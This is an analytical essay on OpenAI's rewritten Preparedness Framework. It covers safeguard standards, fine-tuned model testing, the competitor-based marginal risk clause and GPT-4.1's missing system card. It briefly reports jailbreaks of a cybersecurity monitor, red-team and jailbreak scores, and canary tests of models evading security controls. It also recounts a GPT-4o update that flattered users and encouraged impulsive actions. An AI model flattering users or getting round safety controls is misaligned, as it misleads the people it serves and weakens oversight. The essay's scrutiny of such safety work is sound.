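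OpenAI's own experience is also hardest to separate from other companies' ideas here. OpenAI said its reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rival company's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, but that doesn't show whether it copied the idea or arrived at it independently. Both could be partly true, since the reports solve a problem that was visible in OpenAI's own system cards. OpenAI also credited outside experts, but did not say who they were or what they had advised.

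In the subtitle of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". He thought the structure was more sensible and that OpenAI was now thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. His main complaint was that the framework barely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. They have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that, as he pointed out, is compatible with any level of danger.

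OpenAI sets a passing mark for each safeguard case by case, and version 2 of the framework contains no minimum. A company could require, for example, that skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in a thousand hours, or in only ten, and either would fit the text. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026 despite six known universal jailbreaks of its cybersecurity monitor, nobody outside the company could have told from version 2 whether that was good enough.

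Stein-Perlman also doubted some of the evidence OpenAI proposed to use, such as the number of jailbreaks found in past releases. He objected that this number is weak evidence of how well a new model would withstand repeated attacks by a sophisticated team, which is a serious gap if a single successful team could do unacceptable harm.

The beta's test of safeguards measured the wrong thing, but it gave a definite result. An outsider with the test results could have checked whether the model scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. The new requirements are more thorough, but whether they are also stronger, as OpenAI promised in the blog post, depends on how much proof the company demands in each case.

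### Safety drills

Under the beta, the SAG was to call for safety drills, ideally at least once a year, to build the organization's "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. By April 2025, sixteen months after the beta came out, OpenAI should have held at least one. It did not say in the framework or the blog post whether it had held any, or what it had learned from them, so this lesson has the least published evidence behind it.

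Red-teaming is also an odd replacement for drills, because a company with excellent safeguards can still handle an emergency badly. Red-teaming tests whether a safeguard breaks, while a drill tests whether people know who decides, how quickly they can act, and whether they will stop a profitable launch. OpenAI had this last point in mind in 2023, when it wrote that drills should cover how to stress-test its response against the pressures of its business and culture.

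The beta included a scenario that would have suited a drill, in which OpenAI's staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that its cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. A real case developed faster in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in Astra's coding and cybersecurity skills, and that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI told the public promptly, so the lack of emphasis on drills evidently did not stop it from acting, but people handle overnight decisions like this one better with practice.

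### The promise to test fine-tuned models

The change log is incomplete, and thezvi warned readers not to rely on it for that reason. The best-known omission concerns the beta's promise to test versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who accused the company of dropping this promise quietly, was still "overall happy" with the rewrite, according to Goldman and Kahn. He noted that it had probably taken a lot of work that nobody strictly required, and he accepted that people could disagree about whether tests of fine-tuned models are needed.

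The two texts mostly bear out his complaint. The relevant entry in the change log says that OpenAI is providing more detail on elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out everything a model can do, and that it will consider a range of techniques. It does not mention that one of those techniques used to be a promise. Version 2 deals with fine-tuning in three places:

- In section 3.1, OpenAI writes that its tests should reflect the access an attacker will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".
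- In section 3.2, it treats letting customers fine-tune an existing model as a possible reason to assess that model again.
- In a footnote, it says that a model it has fine-tuned itself from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly.

OpenAI therefore replaced a general promise with a conditional one, and did not list the change among those it had made. Goldman and Kahn slightly overstated it when they wrote that the framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, since OpenAI still expects these tests when it releases a model's weights.

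The condition makes some sense for people who use a model only through ChatGPT. They can't retrain it, so testing a version that never refuses fairly shows what they could get out of it. But someone who steals the weights can retrain the model. Version 2 requires High-standard security only for models that reach High, and if testers never fine-tune a model, they may not discover that a thief could raise it to High. Fine-tuned tests would also give OpenAI a margin for error. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the company describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, when the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound.

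OpenAI had never fully kept the promise. Before the rewrite, Adler had praised it in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* as the strongest commitment of its kind and one that no other AI company had made, but he found limited evidence that OpenAI was following through. A commenter on his essay, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning then that the testing would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

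Stein-Perlman's claim that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning part is slightly too strong. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI listed custom training among its methods and gave results for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which scored 10% on one of three laboratory-related computer tasks and zero on the others. But GPT-4o was already an older model, which fits the Financial Times report that OpenAI had fine-tuned only less capable models. In the deep research card a month later, OpenAI still said it aimed to use custom training, but left it out of the examples of what it had done.

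OpenAI treated outside audits similarly. In the beta, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. In version 2, it says it will work with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants this and they are available, but the change log does not mention the difference. Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the old promise too. The same could be said of the change on fine-tuning. A company may well learn from experience that keeping a promise requires too many resources or adds too little, but it should then list that among its lessons. If OpenAI had compared fine-tuned models with ordinary helpful-only ones and found little difference, publishing the comparison would have answered Adler and provided some of the missing evidence for the fourth reason.

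OpenAI did keep the narrower promise when it prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss. According to *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers made the model as dangerous as they could by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats and on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The trained model still did worse than o3, which was below High in both areas, and this contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI could therefore run such tests on a recent model when it chose to, though doing so for one release is easier than doing it every few weeks.

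OpenAI also asked outsiders to check how it had tested whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. OpenAI's guidelines limited the review to suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that the company could carry out within 14 business days.

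## More developers at the frontier: sharing knowledge or answering competition

The remaining reason in section 1.1 of version 2 is that more laboratories were building frontier models, so OpenAI should share its thinking and contribute to common work on safety, including efforts to promote "advanced protection measures in a world of continual frontier AI proliferation".

The premise is easy to accept, and OpenAI did share useful material in version 2, especially in an appendix of possible safeguards and ways to test them. Another laboratory could borrow, for example, the canary evaluation, in which testers check whether a model can get past a deliberately weakened version of the company's security controls. OpenAI wrote that these examples aimed "to provide insight on our thinking", which closely matches the stated reason, but it had also published the earlier beta version of the framework.

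The same premise also supports the less generous conclusion that OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm if dangerous capabilities spread to companies that don't protect them. OpenAI drew this conclusion nine pages later, in the marginal risk clause. Its change log describes the clause as clarifying its "focus on marginal risk". The beta did compare models with what people could already do without them, but its release rule made no exception for competitors' behaviour.

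### What the clause allows

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The clause concerns a case in which another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

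- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

OpenAI does not say what would count as rigorous confirmation, and it does not require anyone outside the company to check. It also does not say whether it would restore its old safeguards if the rival fixed or withdrew its model.

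Suppose, for example, that a rival releases a model that anyone can download. OpenAI's biology tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and that its refusals are easy to remove. OpenAI protects its own High-capability model with refusals, monitoring and identity checks, and considers dropping the identity checks for some questions about laboratory work. OpenAI could not use the rival model's biology capability to justify weaker protection against hacking, because the clause applies only to the capability area concerned.

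Whether relaxing the safeguards adds risk depends on who could use the rival's model instead. Suppose 100 people want to make a pathogen. OpenAI's full safeguards would stop 95 of them and the relaxed ones would stop 80, so 15 more people would get help. If all 15 could have got the same help from the rival's model, relaxing the safeguards adds no risk. But a downloaded model may need expensive hardware and some skill to run. If 40% of the 15 can't manage that, six people get help they would not otherwise have had. The framework gives no way to tell whether six is a meaningful increase.

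The promise to stay more protective than the rival adds little in this case. The rival's model stops nobody, so OpenAI would keep the promise even if its own safeguards stopped only one person in 100. The limit on overall risk is the condition that matters, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate.

OpenAI would then have to announce the adjustment, but would not have to name the rival. thezvi thought OpenAI should have to name the rival and explain what the rival was doing wrong. That would put pressure on the rival, though would-be attackers might also learn which model to download.

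### How Fortune described the clause

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model that presented "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Their summary differs from both of OpenAI's texts:

| | Section 4.3 of version 2 | OpenAI's blog post | Fortune's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Released a "high-risk system" without comparable safeguards | Released a similar model |
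| What OpenAI may do | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area | Adjust its requirements | Release a model that presents critical risk |
| Conditions | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful increase in overall risk, public acknowledgement, safeguards more protective than the rival's, and information to show this | The same, except for the promise to share information | None mentioned |

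Later in the article, Goldman and Kahn quoted the blog post's first sentence about the clause, but not the next one, which contains the conditions. Their summary also suggests that OpenAI can release a Critical model only after a rival does. But version 2 lets OpenAI release one whatever its rivals do, as long as its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and OpenAI released Astra on that basis. The clause affects how strong those safeguards have to be.

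Fortune was right that the clause extends to Critical capabilities, which is hard to tell from the blog post. But in April 2025 OpenAI had not specified any safeguards for that level, and it had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it did. The clause therefore had no Critical safeguards to lower, and its wording does not lift the halt.

### The competition in early 2025

OpenAI had good reason to think about rivals. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, and let anyone download its weights. About a week later, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and it still had not published one when OpenAI released version 2 of the Preparedness Framework three weeks later.

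Miranda Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that a pattern was emerging of developers launching models well before publishing the documentation they had promised, or without publishing it at all. She concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

Open models like R1 are the most likely to trigger the clause, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals, and the developer cannot monitor how the model is used or recall it. A missing safety report, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, makes it harder for OpenAI to confirm whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own. But OpenAI had no immediate use for the clause after either release, because it judged its own models to be below High and so had no High safeguards to relax.

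### Whether competition was the real motive

The clause appeared days after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time, and some critics saw it as an admission. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused AI companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable systems while admitting the dangers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that none of its safety statements were fixed. He wrote, "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety."

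Tegmark's complaint is about the race as a whole. It counts against the clause only if OpenAI would probably keep stronger safeguards without the clause. Marcus's argument depends on this premise too, and also on OpenAI being willing to use the clause when its conditions are not met. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards only when doing so added no risk, that would hardly show that competition had overridden safety.

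Zach Stein-Perlman is also a harsh critic of OpenAI, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he called this part of the framework good. He didn't trust the company to stay more protective than a rival if it lowered its safeguards, but he thought a promise to say so publicly and share evidence was better than the alternative. He also thought the framework was already too weak to constrain OpenAI, and that the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. If he is right, a company under pressure would lower its safeguards with or without the clause, but the clause makes it more likely to do so openly.

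The strongest argument for the clause itself is that one developer's restraint prevents less harm once the same capability is available elsewhere. This argument depends on several premises:

- The people OpenAI turns away can get equally good help from the rival. In the invented case, this was false for six of the 15.
- The rival's model will remain available. This is nearly certain for downloaded weights, but a company that runs its model on its own servers could add safeguards the following week.
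- OpenAI's restraint has little influence on anyone else. If its example would push a rival to add safeguards, or help persuade a government to require them, relaxing its own has a cost that is easy to leave out of an estimate of risk.

The last premise is the most doubtful. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could stay slightly more protective than the least careful company while all of them lowered their standards. thezvi thought the clause could discourage recklessness, because a reckless company gains less if its competitors can follow and OpenAI publicly draws attention to its behaviour. But he noted that developers would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, since two laboratories could otherwise each call the other reckless. He suggested that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the rival's and that its protections included all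 of the rival's and more. He also warned that the clause would make an easy excuse, especially if the rival's model was well behind OpenAI's.

The argument also works only for misuse. An attacker can use a rival's model instead of OpenAI's, but each misaligned model is a separate danger, so releasing a second one adds to the total risk. If OpenAI estimates overall risk honestly, it should therefore not relax its safeguards against misalignment, but the clause does not rule this out.

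Even if the argument succeeds, competition remains part of the explanation. An adjustment that leaves the overall risk unchanged does not make anyone safer, so OpenAI must have another reason to want it. The obvious reason is that safeguards are expensive and inconvenient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring the company's models during training and testing took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work. A rival that skips such measures can sell a cheaper and more permissive product.

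The clause is therefore hard to explain without competition. But competition may not have driven the rest of the rewrite, since OpenAI could have added the clause to the beta without removing persuasion or changing how it judged safeguards.

### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly invoked the clause by December 2026. When its models reached the thresholds, it justified releasing them by pointing to its own safeguards. In July 2025, it wrote that treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology meant "activating the associated safeguards". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly justifies releasing OpenAI's first Critical model. The leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from the SAG. OpenAI had searched for ways around them with automated attacks, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 computing hours on specialized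 chips.

Astra is also evidence against the strongest version of Marcus's claim. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". A company responding only to competition would probably have accepted less delay, although OpenAI also had its reputation to protect after the Hugging Face incident.

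OpenAI came closest to using the reasoning behind the clause in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers compared a version they had deliberately made dangerous with other companies' open models, and concluded that it did not substantially advance what such models could do in biology. OpenAI could make this argument about marginal risk without the clause because it had judged the model to be below High.

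OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Under section 4.2 of version 2, the SAG considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. None of the clause's conditions apply to this review, so the SAG could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model was already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce this or stay more protective than the rival.

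There is no public sign that the SAG has done so, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out. The lack of an announcement is good evidence that OpenAI has not openly used the clause, but much weaker evidence that competitors have not influenced its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework but did not say whether it would keep the clause.

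## GPT-4.1 and the question of which models are covered

OpenAI's rules on testing and safeguards apply only to releases that the Preparedness Framework covers. The framework's scope became a public question in the week of the rewrite. On 14 April 2025, a day before publishing version 2, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Goldman and Kahn also reported this explanation.

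### What GPT-4.1 could do

GPT-4.1 is a general-purpose model that answers without first reasoning step by step. OpenAI launched it with two smaller and cheaper versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the models improved on GPT-4o mainly in writing code, following instructions and using long documents. They could read up to 1 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, up from 128,000 for GPT-4o. OpenAI let all developers build the models into their own products through its programming interface (API), but did not offer them in ChatGPT.

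OpenAI published these scores with the launch, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported problems in real software) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot (editing code in a set format) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
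| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.1 scored higher than every other model in the table at fixing software, but it trailed o1 and o3-mini on the other three tests. Whether it belonged to OpenAI's frontier therefore depends on which ability you consider. Its coding result complicates OpenAI's explanation, because coding is relevant to two of the three Tracked Categories, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

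OpenAI also planned to switch off GPT-4.5 in the API within three months, since GPT-4.1 was as good or better on many key capabilities and cost much less. OpenAI had published the *GPT-4.5 System Card* in February, even though its tests had found no significant increase in risk. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice to switch moved to a model that had no such safety report.

### The test in version 2

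Version 2 covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. In section 3.2, OpenAI gave four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
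- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update or a distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly and significantly more capable.

A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. The footnote to this last example ordinarily exempts fine-tuned, distilled and quantized versions of a model below High from extra safety measures. Quantized versions store the model's weights less precisely so that they cost less to run.

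If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision, whereas it only advises on releases. OpenAI did not say who decides that a case is unclear and brings it to the SAG, and it did not promise to publish the SAG's decisions.

In April 2025, OpenAI had not rated any model High, so no Safeguards Report could have excluded anything. Coverage depended on what counted as a plausible chance and on the meaning of "frontier", which OpenAI illustrated in section 3.2 but did not define.

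The example about unexpected gains is hard to apply, because someone has to test a model to find out that it is unexpectedly capable, and OpenAI requires its scalable evaluations only for models that the framework already covers. Ordinary benchmarks can give some warning. For instance, a rise from 33% to 55% on a benchmark for fixing software is a good reason to run the hacking tests. But a coding benchmark would not reveal that a model had become much better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

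### Applying the test to three releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 while the beta was still in force. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* calls GPT-4.1 the first model since OpenAI announced its changes, but the model came out the day before the announcement. Under the beta, OpenAI had promised to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. GPT-4.1's 21-point gain over GPT-4o at fixing software looks like such a change.

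Yet when CyberScoop asked about GPT-4.1, a spokesperson pointed to the test in version 2. That test is more lenient here because it depends on how close a model might be to a threshold, not on how much it has improved. By that standard, OpenAI was probably right to leave GPT-4.1 out. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3, which it said set a new record on SWE-bench, GPT-4.1's best benchmark in the table. The SAG had found that o3 was below High in every Tracked Category, so a weaker model had little chance of reaching High.

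The spokesperson also cited a 2023 governance post in which OpenAI said it would prioritize models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This standard is much narrower, since it would leave out a model that only matched the best one on the market, however dangerous both were.

Deep research is an easier case because it fits the example about agents that advance the frontier. It is an agent, and even without web access it solved college-level hacking challenges at nearly three times o1's rate. But OpenAI did not publish its system card until 23 days after the launch. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had completed its Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before releasing the product to Pro subscribers. It then tested deep research further before offering it more widely.

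OpenAI was therefore late to publish the card, though it says it did the testing on time. The delay still mattered because OpenAI warned in the card that its models were close to being able to help novices create biological threats. Subscribers had been using the product for three weeks before outside biosecurity experts could read the warning.

Routine updates are at the other end of the scale. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since launch, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, the stage that shapes how a pre-trained model behaves. OpenAI said it checked for severe harm only in "potentially frontier models" and published system cards for "big new launches".

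The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update would not have met the coverage test, because it made the model more agreeable, not more capable of causing severe harm. This fits the framework's purpose, although OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health.

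But updates can also make a model more capable. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had improved GPT-4o's scores on science and mathematics tests. When it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI said it had gradually added many of the new model's improvements in coding and intelligence to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Several updates could each look too small to count as an unexpected jump and still add up to a large one. The general test can deal with this, because the capability thresholds stay fixed as the model improves, but only if OpenAI applies it to every update.

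### What a missing system card can mean

If OpenAI releases a model without a system card, it may have exempted the model from its tests for severe harm, run the tests and kept the results private, or run them and planned to publish the results later. An exemption is the most serious of these if OpenAI has misjudged the model, because nobody knows about the danger. If OpenAI tests the model but never publishes the results, its staff can still act on them, but outsiders can't check the staff's judgement. If it publishes late, outsiders can check that judgement only after people have started using the model.

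| Release | Tests for severe harm | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Before launch | A system card after 23 days |
| GPT-4.1 | Not stated | No system card, but results of other safety tests after 30 days |
| GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 | Required only if OpenAI considered it potentially frontier | No system card, but an account of what went wrong after a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | During training and before launch | A system card on the day of launch |

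In its release notes for May 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini went through "standard safety evaluations". In the deep research card, OpenAI used almost the same phrase for its tests of disallowed content and listed the Preparedness evaluations separately. This suggests that OpenAI may have skipped the tests for biology, hacking and self-improvement on GPT-4.1, but it could also have run them without mentioning it.

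Version 2 allows any of these outcomes. In section 5.2, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying a model, but only for "major deployments" and without a deadline. In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI defined neither "major" nor "frontier", so it could test a model under the framework and still decide that the release was not important enough to report.

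### The explanation in May and the Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini to all ChatGPT users. According to VentureBeat, Michelle Pokrass, who led post-training research at OpenAI, wrote that the company had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only through the API but that users had asked for it in ChatGPT.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then explained more fully why GPT-4.1 had no system card. He said that the model introduced no new modality (a kind of input or output, such as speech) and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This explanation was more useful than the word "frontier" because people could compare GPT-4.1 with a named model. By then they could also read o3's system card and see that o3 had not reached High. On 14 April they could do neither, because o3 was not yet out.

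Heidecke compared the models on a single scale of intelligence, but the framework sets separate thresholds for separate abilities. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at something that matters to an attacker. For example, GPT-4.1's ability to read a million tokens at once might help someone search a large program for security flaws, and OpenAI had tests that could have shown whether it did.

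On the same day, OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with safety results for many of its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, system cards describe a model's safety at launch, while OpenAI meant to update the hub periodically. VentureBeat reported these results for GPT-4.1, on scales from 0 to 1:

| What the test measures | GPT-4.1's score |
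|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers to standard requests | 0.99 |
| Avoiding unsafe answers to more difficult requests | 0.86 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 |
| Resisting StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks | 0.23 |
| Obeying the developer's system-level instructions when a user contradicts them | 0.71 |
| Answering short factual questions correctly (SimpleQA) | 0.40 |

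The StrongReject score was worse than those of o3 and GPT-4o mini. It looks alarming next to the 0.93 OpenAI had reported for deep research, but the two numbers may not be comparable. OpenAI has scored this test both across all jailbreaks and across only the most effective tenth, which gives a much lower number.

None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The hub therefore provided some of the information a system card would have contained, but not the part that concerns the Preparedness Framework. Engadget noted that OpenAI runs the tests itself and chooses which results to share. OpenAI described the hub as a "snapshot" containing a subset of its results and referred readers to its system cards for more, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

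Before the hub existed, customers had to rely on outside testers. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, set up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray from the subject or allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI had used instructions that worked well with GPT-4o, so the result mainly shows what happens when a business switches models without rewriting its instructions. The testers got better results with new instructions, which took them four to five hours to write.

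This is far below the framework's definition of severe harm, but customers would want to know about it before switching. Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI expected many businesses to upgrade, because OpenAI had presented GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o.

### Whether "frontier" had become an excuse

Miranda Bogen, who had warned about changing standards, also criticized the framework's focus on frontier models. She told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models.

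The criticism is partly right. OpenAI had a defensible reason to think that GPT-4.1 could not cause severe harm, so the distinction was more than a pretext. But the company did not use the word "frontier" consistently. The day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI counted among its frontier releases o3-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and GPT-4.5, which trailed o1 in science and mathematics. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.5 and beat both it and o3-mini at fixing software, so it is hard to see why GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model too.

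OpenAI could answer that what counts as a frontier model changes over time. GPT-4.5 was its largest model, so the company couldn't be sure of its abilities before testing it. By April, OpenAI had tested GPT-4.5, deep research and o3, so another model of similar or lesser ability was less likely to surprise it. This is a sensible way to decide how much testing a model needs, but a less convincing reason to publish nothing, since a one-page explanation with a few test scores would have let outsiders check the reasoning.

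### The promise to publish and the pace of testing

OpenAI published its findings with o3 and o4-mini the day after making its promise. It didn't clearly break the promise with GPT-4.1 either, because it decides which models are frontier models. But outsiders can't easily hold the company to the promise, since they can't tell in advance which launches will come with a report. The report can also evidently come more than three weeks after the launch, because OpenAI counted deep research among the releases where it had already published its findings with the model.

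GPT-4.1 is also relevant to the claim that automated tests could keep pace with releases. If the tests were as quick to rerun as OpenAI suggested in the blog post, GPT-4.1 was an ideal model to run them on, and the results could have settled the dispute. OpenAI published no results, but that doesn't show that the tests were too slow, since it may have run them or seen no need to. With deep research, OpenAI finished the tests in time but not the written report. Faster testing doesn't shorten the work of explaining the results, and the public learns nothing new unless the company publishes them.

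The failed GPT-4o update suggests a further limit of the Preparedness tests, which can detect only what someone has thought to measure, however often OpenAI repeats them. The update made the model excessively agreeable. The Preparedness tests cover different dangers, and OpenAI had no other test for agreeableness in its release process. Its automated tests looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

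OpenAI later reported on its lesser models more fully. In August 2025, the *GPT-5 System Card* included an appendix with evaluations of the smaller GPT-5 models, including the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. By May 2026, the company was publishing a separate card, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for a model meant for everyday conversation. That month OpenAI also wrote a document to meet Californian and European rules. It covers reporting on models, so this reporting no longer depends only on which models the company chooses to call frontier.

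## Why the framework appeared one day before o3 and o4-mini

In its blog post of 15 April 2025, OpenAI explained why it had rewritten the framework but not why it published the new version that day. It also didn't mention that o3 and o4-mini would come out the next day. Some people found the timing suspicious because of what else happened that week.

### From the first announcement to the launch

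The earliest public sign of the rewrite came in February, when OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it was "actively working on a revised version" of the Preparedness Framework and planned to publish it later that year. OpenAI had prepared the update for the AI summit in Paris.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | OpenAI says that it is revising the beta |
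| Mid-February | Sandhini Agarwal begins to lead the SAG |
| 25 February | OpenAI publishes the deep research system card, with ratings under the beta |
| About 24 March | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela leaves his post as head of Preparedness |
| 11 April | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has cut its testing time |
| 14 April | Candela announces his move; OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card |
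| 15 April | Obsolete asks OpenAI for comment; OpenAI publishes version 2 shortly afterwards, around noon |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini |

The dates of the two staffing changes are approximate. Candela wrote on LinkedIn on 14 April that he had changed jobs three weeks earlier, and a spokesperson told Obsolete the next day that the SAG had been working under Agarwal for two months.

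Candela had taken over the Preparedness team in July 2024, when OpenAI moved his predecessor, Aleksander Madry, to research on reasoning. After leaving the team in 2025, Candela stayed at OpenAI as a self-described intern on a healthcare AI team and wrote that he was glad to be doing hands-on work again. The spokesperson said that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework and would probably keep some role in preparedness. If he was that involved, OpenAI had probably drafted much of the framework by late March. Nothing in Candela's announcement suggests that he left the team in protest, but it doesn't show what he thought of the final text.

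OpenAI had meanwhile spread the team's work among several groups and moved governance to the SAG. The spokesperson said Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including deciding which protections a model needs.

Many of the people who had overseen safety under the beta had also left or changed jobs. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a major release, had five OpenAI employees besides Sam Altman when it formed in May 2024. By April 2025, only two of them still had the same or similar jobs. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalized that it was hard to tell, even from inside, what the company had promised and who was working on it. Many OpenAI employees may therefore not know why the framework came out on 15 April.

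### Five possible explanations

There are at least five ways to explain the date, and each leads to different expectations about the evidence:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted current rules in place for a major launch | Version 2 appears just before a frontier model, and OpenAI applies it to that model |
| The beta would have blocked o3 | o3 would have scored high in some area of the beta, even with its protections |
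| OpenAI expected a model to reach High soon | Version 2 appears before the first such model, but on no particular day |
| OpenAI was answering bad press | OpenAI starts the work, or changes the date, after the bad press, and the text deals with the complaints |
| OpenAI was following an outside timetable | The date matches a legal or diplomatic deadline, and the text reflects what the deadline was for |

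More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, OpenAI might have rewritten the framework because it expected models to reach its High capability threshold, and then chosen the date because of a launch.

The timing could also have been a coincidence. OpenAI launched a model every three to four weeks in this period, so a randomly chosen day had a roughly 3% to 5% chance of falling the day before a launch. Those low odds make a connection with o3 likely, but they don't help much in choosing among the other explanations, because most of them involve such a connection.

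### Current rules for a major launch

OpenAI mentioned o3 twice in version 2 of the framework. In section 3.2, it gave o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models that it plans to release and that the framework therefore covers. In the definition of Critical self-improvement, it used the step from o1 to o3 as an example of one generation of progress. These mentions are weak evidence of a link to the o3 release, because OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and would naturally have used its newest model as an example in any document it wrote that spring.

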